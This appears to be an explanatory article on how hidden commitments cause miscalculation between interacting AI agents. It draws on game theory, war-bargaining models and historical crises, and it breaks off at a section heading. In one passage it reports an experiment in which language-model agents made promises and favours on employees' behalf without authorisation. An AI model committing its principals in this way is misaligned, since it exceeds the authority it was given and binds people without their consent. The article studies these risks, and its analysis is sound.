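# Hidden prior commitments and miscalculation among interacting AI agents

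## What a commitment is and how it can be hidden

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a restriction that a party places on its own later choices and cannot undo without serious loss, if at all. A firm makes a commitment when it signs a contract with a heavy penalty clause, as does a general who burns the bridge behind the army.

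AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. When two of them interact, either may already be under a commitment, often one made by its operator, the person or organisation that instructs the agent and for whom it acts. For example, a company might tell its purchasing agent never to pay above a certain price, then leave it to negotiate overnight with a supplier's agent.

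A commitment is hidden when another party acts without knowing that it exists, what it says, what triggers it or how firmly it binds. The danger is miscalculation, which is a choice that is reasonable given one's beliefs but harmful because those beliefs about the other side's response are wrong. For example, a supplier's agent that doesn't know about a limit on the buyer's agent may hold out for a concession the buyer's agent cannot make, and both companies lose the sale. Between agents that control weapons or large trading positions, the same mistake could start a conflict that neither operator wanted.

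### Why binding oneself can be an advantage

The modern theory of commitment begins with Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, which argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would go higher. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them. The buyer would now refuse any price above $16,000, so the seller can only accept that offer or lose the sale.

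A person deciding alone never loses by having an extra option, since they can ignore it. In dealings with others, having fewer options can bring a better result because the other side adapts to them, but it can adapt only to what it knows about. Schelling called the buyer's bet "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. A buyer who keeps the bet secret is just as constrained but gains no influence over the seller.

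Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is built on this mistake. The Soviet Union has installed a doomsday machine that will automatically answer any nuclear attack by destroying life on earth, but has told nobody. A deranged American general sends bombers on his own authority, and the American president learns of the machine when it is too late to stop every plane. Princeton's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), written for a game theory course, explains that automation made the threat believable even though no sane leader would choose to carry it out. The guide adds that the threat could not deter anyone while it was secret, so the Soviets should have announced the machine and invited American officials to inspect it. The title character makes the same complaint in a line that Lindley (2009) quotes: the "whole point of the doomsday machine... is lost... if you keep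 it a secret". According to The India Forum (2025), Schelling said in a 2013 interview that Kubrick had drawn on one of his articles and had used him as a consultant.

Perimetr is a partial real-life parallel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* describes it as a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation that the Soviet Union tested in November 1984 and concealed. Colonel Valery Yarynich of the Strategic Rocket Forces told his superiors that hiding it contradicted the theory of deterrence. Sources disagree about how automatic the system was. A reply in the online discussion *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) denies that it could respond automatically at all, so Perimetr is better evidence that such a system can be kept secret than that it can be made irrevocable.

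### Threats, promises and a worked example

A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other players choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing their choice alone.

A threat is a declaration that one will harm the other side if it does, or fails to do, a particular thing; a promise offers a benefit on similar terms. Either is credible when others have good reason to believe that the speaker will carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a landowner who threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant unless a neighbour sells an adjoining plot. The plant would hurt the landowner too, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. The threat becomes credible if the landowner first signs a contract to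 supply farmers with treated sewage and can get out of it only if the neighbour's land becomes available. Some textbooks use "commitment" only for unconditional moves, as Collins does in *Strategic moves and commitment*, which treats threats and promises separately. Schelling also uses the word for conditional commitments.

The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, Nora and Emil, head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Nora's payoff comes first in each cell below.

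| | Emil swerves | Emil goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Nora swerves | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Nora goes straight | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

The game has three equilibria, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains for a similar game between two countries. In two of them, one side goes straight and the other yields. In the third, both choose at random, and with these payoffs each goes straight one time in ten.

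Now let Emil pull off his steering wheel and throw it out of the window where Nora can see it. She can only choose between −100 and −10, so she swerves and Emil collects 10. If he removes the wheel secretly, her choice rests on a guess. Say she believes that Emil is committed to going straight with probability *p*, and that otherwise he will swerve. Her expected payoffs are:

- going straight: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
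- swerving: 0(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = −10*p*

Nora's best reply is to go straight whenever 10 − 110*p* is greater than −10*p*, which means whenever she puts the chance of a hidden commitment, *p*, below 0.1.

Suppose Nora estimates that 5 per cent of the drivers she meets have no steering wheel. She expects an average of 4.5 from going straight and −0.5 from swerving, so she goes straight. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the true share is 20 per cent, she averages −12 and crashes in one encounter in five. Swerving every time would have averaged −2. If she could see which drivers were committed, she would yield to those and go straight against the others, for an average of 6. The committed drivers also do worse, because each loses 100 in a crash when a visible commitment would have earned 10.

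Overestimating the chance that the other driver is committed does less damage. If Nora puts it at 15 per cent when it is really 2 per cent, she swerves and nobody crashes, but she averages −0.2 instead of the 7.8 she could have had by going straight.

The threshold falls as the crash gets worse. If a crash means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, going straight is worthwhile only when the chance of a hidden commitment is below one in a hundred. Worse conflicts therefore require a player to estimate a rare event more precisely, usually with little experience to go on. The one-in-ten figure also assumes that an uncommitted Emil always swerves. If he might go straight anyway, the chance of a hidden commitment has to be even lower for going straight to be worthwhile.

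### What can stay hidden, and from whom

Computer scientists who study agents break a commitment into parts. *Empty Commitments* (2026) adopts a scheme from earlier work in which one party owes another an action within a certain time once some condition holds, unless a stated release applies. An outsider may be unaware of the entire commitment or only some parts of it, and four kinds of ignorance matter most.

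- The existence of the commitment. Nora does not know that some cars have no steering wheel, or that this one has none.
- Its content. A supplier's agent may know that the buyer's agent has a price limit without knowing the figure.
- Its trigger. The Princeton guide points out that a doomsday machine set to ignore small attacks would invite a series of them, each just too small to set it off. Keeping the threshold secret removes that temptation, but leaves the other side to discover the line by crossing it.
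- Its binding force. A country could announce a doomsday machine and build only an impressive shell. Equally, an adversary could take a real machine for a shell.

An announcement can work even when the other side doubts that it is binding. If Emil declares that he cannot steer, Nora should swerve even if she thinks there is only an 11 per cent chance that he is telling the truth, because that is above the threshold. The Royal Swedish Academy makes a related point about deterrence, that a country can commit itself to retaliation that is likely enough rather than certain. The danger arises when past bluffs have pushed belief below the threshold and the next declaration is true. Schelling noted that even the party making a commitment may not know exactly how strong it is.

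It also matters who is unaware of the commitment. If the other agent doesn't know about it, that agent misjudges the response, as Nora did. If the other agent has worked it out but its operator hasn't, the operator can overrule a sensible concession and order the agent to stand firm. Even the committed agent's own operator may not know. In Kubrick's film, the general exploits Plan R, which lets a lower commander order a nuclear strike, and the president has never heard of it. An operator who doesn't know about the commitment can't warn the other side or call it off.

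Language-model agents already create the conditions for this last case. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for two employees had to decide who would do which piece of work. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other side a favour, such as a review or an "I owe you one", and none of the employees who would have to honour these offers had authorised them. Such offers appeared in 11 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 5 and in none with GPT-5.6 Sol. They almost never changed the outcome, and it is doubtful whether they bound anyone. But the experiment does show that an agent can make a promise on an employee's behalf without asking first.

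A secret commitment differs from a secret capability. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy pursued the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear weapon. The weapon could not deter the Navy because the Navy did not know about it, according to a paper from the US Air Force's Air University. But the weapon was a secret capability rather than a commitment, because the submarine's officers could still choose not to fire it, a choice that a doomsday machine removes.

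### Forms of commitment in AI agents

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides commitment devices into "soft" ones, which penalize breaking one's word, and "hard" ones, which remove the option of breaking it. Most things people loosely call an agent's commitments are soft or conditional.

| Form | How it restricts the agent | Does it strictly bind? |
|---|---|---|
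| Standing instructions | The operator's text tells the agent what to accept or refuse | Only if the agent reliably obeys and nobody can change the text in time |
| Fixed policy | A program or trained model always answers a given situation in the same way | Yes, if nobody can override or replace it during the encounter |
| Smart contract | A program on a shared ledger pays out deposited money when a condition is met | Yes for the deposit, unless someone keeps the power to alter the program |
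| Bound subagent | One agent starts another with fixed orders | Yes, if it cannot call the subagent back |
| Legal contract or escrow | A penalty or held deposit makes a breach expensive | Up to the size of the loss |
| Promise in conversation | The agent states what it will do | No, unless something else backs it |

Standing instructions are the most common of these and the hardest to classify. A passage on human bargaining agents in Schelling's essay fits them well. Instructions strengthen the bargaining position of the person who gave them if they are hard to change and the other side can see this, as when a messenger has travelled too far to receive new orders before the deadline. An AI agent whose operator is asleep may be in the messenger's position, while one whose operator answers within seconds is not. The agent's counterpart may be unable to tell which of the two it faces.

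Contracts can also fail to bind. In the house example, the seller could find the third party and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists further weaknesses of commitment devices: contracts cannot foresee every case and are costly to enforce, reputation works only if others monitor conduct accurately and the parties care about the future, and someone can modify a program after the other side has inspected it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes connecting agents to the commitment devices people already use, such as escrow, or designing new ones for them.

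A bare promise is the weakest form of commitment. An assistant that promises to send a reminder tomorrow needs a tool that can send one, and must actually use it. The title of *Empty Commitments* refers to promises that don't meet these conditions. Another agent that relies on such a promise makes the opposite error to Nora's, because it assumes a constraint that doesn't exist.

### The opposite problem: being unable to commit

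Most writing on commitment and cooperation addresses a different problem, in which a party wants to bind itself but cannot. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Neither player lacks any information, and, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes, non-binding promises change nothing because the incentive to break them remains. Dafoe and colleagues show that it would help for one player to bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player must then choose between joint cooperation and joint defection, and prefers to cooperate.

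The Prisoner's Dilemma calls for a device that binds the players, whereas in Chicken with a secret commitment one player is already bound and the remedy is to tell the other. A commitment can also be hidden in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player makes the conditional commitment but the other never learns of it, the other defects as before, the committed player defects in response, and both end up where they would have been without the commitment. In Chicken, concealment turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 100. A hidden commitment does most harm when the committed action is disastrous in combination with the other side's ordinary behaviour.

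### How researchers describe the risk for AI

Hughes, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect many providers to offer many kinds of assistant, and think this variety could lead to an "arms race" in commitments. In their example, two friends, Rita and Robert, prefer different restaurants and leave the booking to their assistants. The assistant that commits fastest and most firmly secures its own user's choice. The other user has fewer options and may feel coerced, which over time can erode trust between the friends, and the friends may not realise that the assistants are the cause. The stakes are higher if Rita and Robert are elected representatives dividing public money. The chapter also describes benefits, since assistants able to make verifiable commitments could reach agreements that people negotiating face to face would miss. Most of the argument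 concerns commitments that the other side can see, as when a driver throws away a steering wheel. The chapter touches on concealment only in the remark that the users may not understand what has happened to them.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the ability to commit "dual-use". An agent that can bind itself to erase private data is easier to trust, but criminals who can bind themselves to restore stolen files after payment can collect ransom more easily. The researchers also warn of rigid or mistaken commitments, and of commitment races, in which parties compete to bind themselves first. They treat information asymmetries and commitment as separate risk factors that can overlap, and hidden commitments fall under both.

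Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives operators a reason to hand control to agents. An operator who does this secretly loses the ability to correct mistakes and gains no deterrence. Even if operators formally keep an override, it may not help. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to stop it, but they trusted the system.

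## How an unseen commitment makes a bargain fail

In Chicken each driver has only two choices, but most real disputes leave room for compromise. Two companies can settle on a price between their opening offers, and two states can divide a territory. A hidden commitment can still lead to a conflict when both parties would prefer one of the available compromises. This can happen even if the party making the offer correctly estimates the chance of a commitment, which Nora did not do. Political scientists studying the causes of war worked out why.

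### Fearon's bargaining model

Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so two states that knew how it would end could both gain by agreeing on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents them from reaching such an agreement.

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each person. That is their reservation point, the smallest share a party will accept rather than choose conflict or no deal. Both people prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting, so in whole dollars, either person's share could be anywhere from $31 to $69.

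In general, suppose the prize has size 1, state A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*. A will not accept less than *p* − *a*, and B will not let A have more than *p* + *b*. The shares between these two points form the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so a range exists whenever fighting reduces the two states' combined payoff.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both sides must understand that there is only one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they must be able to divide the prize finely, or make up the difference in money or other favours. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, a prize that presumably could not be shared. Fearon thinks such cases are rare, and that domestic politics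 usually explains why leaders cannot split the prize.

If a range of mutually acceptable agreements nearly always exists, rational leaders must sometimes be unable to find it or to trust an agreement within it. They fail to find it because of private information, including hidden commitments, and each side's incentive to misrepresent what it knows. They distrust an agreement when the sides cannot commit to keeping it.

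Private information can make the range seem to disappear. If both people in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. This is an extreme case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's recently reformed army. Russia refused to make real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

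Conflict can also occur in another version of the model, where A and B agree about who would probably win. A seizes part of a territory, and B must either accept the loss or fight, but A doesn't know how much B minds the cost of war. A larger seizure gains more if B accepts it but is more likely to make B fight. Unless A finds war very costly, its best choice carries some risk of war.

### Adding a hidden commitment

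Suppose one party, the proposer, makes the other, the responder, a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a share of a pie of size 1. An ordinary responder accepts any share of at least 0.3, but one with a hidden commitment accepts nothing below 0.5. If the responder refuses, the resulting conflict leaves the proposer with 0.2. The table shows what the proposer receives.

| | Uncommitted responder | Committed responder |
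|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2, after a conflict |
| Proposer offers 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let *q* be the chance that the responder is committed. The low offer earns the proposer 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.7 − 0.5*q* on average, while the high offer always earns 0.5. The low offer is therefore better whenever *q* is below

(0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) = 0.4.

The numerator is the extra share that a committed responder demands. The denominator is what the proposer loses when the low offer fails and leaves it with 0.2 instead of 0.7.

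At *q* = 0.2, the low offer earns the proposer 0.6 on average. A rational proposer makes this offer and accepts a one-in-five risk of conflict. Unlike Nora, this proposer has the probability right, and it would make the same offer again. If it could see which responders were committed, it would offer 0.5 to those and 0.3 to the others. This would avoid all conflicts and raise the proposer's average to 0.66.

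The risk of conflict equals *q*, the share of responders who are committed, up to the threshold, and then falls to zero because the proposer switches to the high offer. The risk is therefore highest just below the threshold, where hidden commitments are common but not quite common enough for the proposer to allow for them. For example, 39 per cent of encounters end in conflict if 39 per cent of responders are committed, but none do if 41 per cent are.

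A more demanding commitment also raises the threshold. If committed responders refuse anything below 0.6, the proposer makes the low offer whenever *q* is below 0.6, because avoiding conflict now means conceding more. A worse conflict lowers the threshold, which falls from 0.4 to about 0.29 if conflict leaves the proposer with nothing.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) derive the same threshold for a state that doesn't know how strong its opponent is. Their version equals the difference between a strong and a weak opponent's chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' war costs. Suppose a secret ally raises the responder's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.65, and war costs each side 0.15. The responder's reservation point rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the proposer gets 0.2 from fighting a responder with an ally.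 The difference in chances of winning is 0.2 and the war costs total 0.3, so the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), which is again 0.4.

A secret ally and a secret restriction on what the responder can accept lead to the same refusal, but they differ in who gains from disclosure. A responder with a secret ally would get 0.5 from fighting, so if it discloses the ally and is offered 0.5, it is no better off than in war, and the proposer collects the whole benefit of peace. A restriction doesn't make the responder any stronger, so if conflict is worth only 0.3 to it, disclosing the restriction raises its payoff from 0.3 to 0.5.

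Disclosure also may not prevent conflict in the second case. Fearon's range always exists because each side's reservation point reflects what it would get from fighting, but an agent can set a self-imposed restriction at any level. If the responder has bound itself to refuse anything below 0.9, the proposer would keep at most 0.1 by agreeing, so it prefers the 0.2 it gets from fighting. The two then fight even though both know the commitment's exact terms.

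### Why an announcement may not help

The committed responder can't solve this problem just by announcing its commitment, because an uncommitted responder would want to make the same announcement to receive 0.5 instead of 0.3. If the announcement alone brought the better offer, every responder would make it, so the proposer would learn nothing from it and would go back to offering 0.3. Fearon proves a general version of this result for announcements that don't directly affect payoffs.

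An announcement is informative when a party that isn't committed would lose too much by making the same one. States can signal commitment by mobilising troops, building weapons, stationing forces abroad, signing alliance treaties or having their leaders stake their reputations at home. These signals reduce uncertainty but don't always reduce the risk of war. Mobilisation, for example, is convincing partly because it makes war more likely, which a bluffing state would want to avoid.

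In July 1914, in the weeks before the First World War, Germany secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia. Russia truthfully warned that it would not tolerate this, but German leaders knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany also hid how firmly it supported Austria-Hungary to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, in Fearon's account, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, when it had become harder for Germany or Austria-Hungary to back down.

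Britain's position was also unclear. According to *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders*, an essay on secret alliances, German leaders chose to attack France through Belgium partly because they were fairly certain Britain would stay out. British officials had spent years planning for a war with Germany but were unwilling to signal clearly what they would do. Historians still dispute how much each of these misjudgements mattered, and some think Germany wanted the war.

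### Whether rational parties can fight from mutual optimism

Fearon noticed a problem with mutual optimism. Each leader should realise that the other side also has information, so its confidence is a reason to doubt their own. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, used this to argue that mutual optimism cannot lead rational parties to war.

They explain it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of the six possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way and won't play with less than a 4. Against an opponent who holds at least a 4, Alice's 4 can only tie or lose, so she should decline. Bob reaches the same conclusion and plays only with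 a 5 or a 6, so now her 5 can only tie or lose too. Each would then agree only with a 6, but two 6s would tie and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays.

An enemy's willingness to fight reveals that it has seen something encouraging. A state that takes this into account becomes less confident, and one of the two states will prefer to settle. Fey and Ramsay show that this result holds under some kinds of imperfect reasoning, such as ignoring bad news. It can fail if a party rules out something true, as a proposer does when it treats a hidden commitment as impossible.

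The argument depends on the rules of the game. War begins only if both sides choose it, and until the last moment either side can choose a settlement, whose terms don't depend on who asked for it. Fey and Ramsay compare this to a telephone hot line. If both states know they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other accepts. They agree that war can follow when a proposer makes a single firm offer and the responder refuses. In their view this isn't mutual optimism, because the proposer learns from the refusal that its opponent is strong. It would now rather settle, but the rules don't allow it another offer.

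Slantchev and Tarar object that these rules allow one side to impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. In their example, war is worth 0.25 to each of two states, and the available settlement gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but the first can choose the settlement on its own, so there is no war, whatever either side believes about its chances.

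They also build a version with a hot line, in which a proposer that is content with the existing division can answer every refusal with a new offer. It never has to make a concession, because it can prevent the dissatisfied side from starting a war by talking for ever. In their view, negotiators make concessions only because talks can end. One refusal also does not always remove the proposer's optimism. Suppose the responder may be weak, moderately strong or very strong, with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1. If the proposer thinks the chances of facing these opponents are five, four and three in twelve, it starts with an offer that only a weak one would accept. After a refusal, a proposer with one final offer left would offer enough to satisfy a moderately strong opponent and still run a three-in-seven risk of war.

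Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that this model contains no mutual optimism, because only the responder has private information. The proposer is optimistic about whether its offer will succeed, which is different from expecting to do well in a war. Fey and Ramsay compare war to a light in an office that two students share. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is there, the presence of both cannot explain why it is on.

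In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), the same pair drop the rule that both sides must choose war and let either side start one. In one of their examples, a country may have a new offensive weapon, only a defence against it, or neither. A country with the defence would win 70 per cent of wars against the weapon and half of all others, so it is optimistic because its average chance of winning is better than even. But countries with the weapon attack whatever it decides, so its own decision matters only against opponents without the weapon, and its chances against them are even. It therefore stays at peace, and two such countries never fight each other even though both are optimistic.

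In another example, war can break out even though every country expects to do worse by fighting than by keeping the peace. Some countries have a weakness that the others can exploit. If each country without the weakness expects all the others like it to attack, its own choice matters only when it faces a vulnerable country. It gains by attacking a vulnerable country, so it attacks. The expected attacks then happen, although peace was equally possible.

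In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) argues that a rational state can stay optimistic about a war even when its enemy is eager to fight. The enemy may be eager because it has good information about its chances, or because it cares so much about the issue that it would fight even if it expected to lose. The state cannot tell which, so the enemy's eagerness gives it less reason to lose confidence. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials doubted they would win but were determined to fight.

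Hidden commitments strengthen Debs's point. A party that has bound itself to fight will do so whether its prospects are good or bad, so its opponent can infer little about its strength from its readiness to fight. An opponent that applies the logic of the dice game would draw the wrong conclusion. The offer model doesn't depend on who is right about the term "mutual optimism". All sides of the debate accept that a firm offer to a responder with private information can end in war. They dispute whether optimism on both sides is the cause, and whether it is realistic to assume that the proposer cannot make another offer.

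### Secret alliances as a test

The offer model predicts how often encounters should end in conflict, but not which ones will. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. A test therefore needs many cases and a record of what one side knew and the other did not. Secret alliances can supply both, because historians have since read many of the treaties.

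States made such treaties fairly often in the nineteenth century. In 1873 Peru and Bolivia secretly agreed to defend each other. When Chile and Bolivia went to war six years later, Chile ended up fighting Peru too, although historians disagree about how much Chile already knew of the pact. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a secret alliance in 1879 and published it in 1888 as a warning to Russia. *Secrecy among Friends*, a study of covert military pacts, finds that states that have made one secret alliance usually keep their later ones secret as well.

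Bas and Schub used these treaties in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they argue that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent anticipates. The opponent's expectations matter because a sensible opponent allows for the possibility of secret allies.

A secret ally can produce mutual optimism. In a hypothetical example, two states each have a strength of 50, and each state's chance of winning equals its side's share of the total strength. One has a secret ally with a strength of 25, so it puts its own chance at 75/125, or 60 per cent. The other suspects that its rival may have secret help and allows for a strength of 5, so it puts its own chance at 50/105, or about 48 per cent. The two estimates add up to 108 per cent, although neither state has made an error of reasoning.

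Bas and Schub concluded that this kind of optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict and a significant factor in relations between states. In the offer model, once a surprise is big enough to cause a refusal, making it bigger may do no more harm. An offer of 0.3 fails whether the responder is holding out for 0.4 or 0.6.

Selection is a serious problem for any test of this kind, because states don't acquire secret allies at random. A government that expects trouble with a neighbour has good reason to look for one, so the same hostility could produce both the alliance and the later dispute, even if the secret itself did no harm. Campbell (2019) modelled the formation of alliances together with the outbreak of conflict and found that alliances neither deter nor provoke aggression. That finding concerns alliances in general, so it doesn't directly contradict Bas and Schub, but it suggests that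 some of the association they found could disappear if alliance formation were modelled too.

Because secrecy persists, a few governments may have made most of the secret treaties. If so, the evidence rests on fewer independent cases than the number of treaties suggests, and something else about those governments might explain their disputes. It is also possible that an opponent's spies discovered a treaty that historians class as secret. The opponent then wouldn't have been surprised, and counting the pair as optimistic would make the effect look smaller than it was. The study therefore supports a link between unseen backing and conflict more firmly than it supports the claim that one causes the other.

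### The Bosnian crisis of 1908

The Bosnian crisis can show the steps that such statistics leave out. Austria-Hungary had administered the Ottoman provinces of Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1878, and in October 1908 it annexed them. Serbia, which had its own ambitions there, called up troops and demanded compensation, counting on Russian support.

By 1909 the alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary had been public for twenty years. Its text obliged Germany to help if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, but left open what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia and Russia responded. In January 1909 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, privately told his Austrian counterpart that Germany would mobilise in that case as well. This widened Germany's commitment beyond what the published treaty suggested.

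For months Serbia and Russia held out for a concession that Austria-Hungary had no intention of making. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia answer yes or no to accepting the annexation, and made clear that without a yes it would let events take their course. Russia gave way, and Serbia followed within days.

This fits the offer model. The two sides couldn't settle while Germany's backing was in doubt, and they settled quickly once it was clear. But Russia might have backed down whatever Germany had promised, because its army had not recovered from the war with Japan. Many historians also think the humiliation of backing down made Russian leaders more determined not to yield again in 1914.

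### From states to AI agents

The offer rule applies to any parties, not just states, when one makes a firm offer without being certain of the other's reservation point and a refusal would cause losses.

In the purchasing example, suppose that a sale creates $100,000 of value for the two companies combined, and that the supplier could get $20,000 by selling elsewhere. Most buyers' agents accept a deal that leaves their company $30,000, which is what it could get from another supplier, but one in five has strict instructions to insist on $50,000. Because the supplier's agent can't see these instructions, it does best by offering $30,000 every time. In 1,000 negotiations, about 200 sales fail, and each failure costs the two companies a combined $50,000, for a total of about $10 million. The supplier may never notice a problem, because its agent earns an average of $60,000 per negotiation, compared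 with the $50,000 it would earn by offering $50,000 every time.

Experience alone won't prevent this failure. An agent that has handled thousands of negotiations can estimate the share of committed buyers far better than a government can estimate its rival's secret alliances. But the proposer in the model already knows that share and still prefers the risky offer. It needs to know which buyers are committed, which it can't learn from a more accurate estimate of the share.

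The historical evidence applies to AI agents less well than the logic does. It comes from governments that took months to negotiate a treaty and faced the same neighbours for decades, so it can't be used to estimate how often software agents will fail to agree. Secret allies also make a state stronger, whereas most restrictions on an AI agent only make it less flexible. Fearon's guarantee that a bargaining range exists therefore doesn't extend to agents. An operator can set any minimum in an agent's instructions, including one that no counterpart would ever accept, and then the deal will fail even with full disclosure.

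Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor, but an agent and its operator are two parties who may know different things. The operator of the buyer's agent might take $40,000 if asked, but the agent refuses because its instructions require $50,000 and nobody is awake to change them. Fearon mentions reputation as one way to make statements believable, but reputation requires repeated dealings in similar situations. An agent that exists for a single task has no reputation of its own, although its operator may have one.

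The dispute over hot lines matters more for software than for diplomacy, because the designer of a negotiation system decides whether a refusal is final. If the system allows a second offer, the proposer's agent can follow a failed $30,000 offer with one of $50,000 and save the sale. But buyers who aren't committed will soon learn to refuse the first offer too, since refusing gains them $20,000. They will accept it only if waiting for the second offer costs them more than that.

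## How commitments made at the same time collide

In the offer model, only the responder had committed itself, so a proposer who could see the commitment could raise its offer. If both sides commit themselves before either learns what the other has done, neither can adapt, just as neither driver in a game of Chicken can swerve if both have already thrown their steering wheels out of the window.

### Why both sides take the risk

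Schelling described this danger in words, and the economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of it in 1982. In his model, two negotiators divide a pie, and each announces a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, the negotiators settle. If not, each either sticks to its demand or backs down and takes what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, neither gets anything.

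A negotiator may lose something by backing down. For example, a political leader who retreats from a public demand might lose the next election. When the negotiators in Crawford's model make their demands, they don't know how large this loss would be, and each later learns only the size of its own. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, explains that the loss is either low or greater than the value of everything being divided. A negotiator who faces the high loss will never back down.

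A negotiator who makes a large demand is therefore betting that it will be bound and the other side will not. Dutta analyses a slightly simpler version, in which each negotiator has the same independent chance, *q*, of facing the high cost and can otherwise back down freely. There is always an equilibrium in which both ask for too much and the talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure, because at any peaceful split somebody is tempted to ask for more, knowing that the other side will probably be able to give way.

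In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen changed one assumption in the model, so that chance alone decides whether an attempted commitment holds, with a probability that doesn't depend on how much the negotiator demanded. According to Dutta, each side then demands the entire amount being divided.

To see why, suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing 100 units. Each can wait or try to bind itself to demanding all 100, and each attempt succeeds half the time. An unbound side takes whatever a bound side leaves, and two unbound sides split the units equally. The table shows the average results, with A's first.

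| | B waits | B tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| A tries to commit | 75, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by trying to commit. A gets 75 instead of 50 if B doesn't try, and 37.5 instead of 25 if B does. The same is true for B, so both try. One time in four, both attempts hold and both sides lose everything. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither side has misjudged the odds, and each would still try to commit after seeing this table.

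A more reliable commitment device makes the outcome worse. If both sides try to commit and each attempt holds 90 per cent of the time, the talks fail in 81 per cent of cases and each side averages 9.5. But a side that waits while the other tries to commit averages only 5, so both still try.

If commitments never fail and making one slightly lowers a side's payoff, a side gains nothing by committing against an opponent who also commits, so it does better to wait. As in Chicken, there are two equilibria in which one side commits and takes everything, and a third in which both choose at random between committing and waiting. If committing lowers a side's payoff by 1 unit, each side in the third equilibrium commits 98 per cent of the time, and they collide in about 96 per cent of encounters.

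In a survey of this research, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) highlights the result that costly commitments with uncertain success can make waste unavoidable. The uncertainty matters because commitments typically affect only who gets what when everyone knows what a party would lose by backing down and the party can choose to do so.

### Whether greed weakens a commitment

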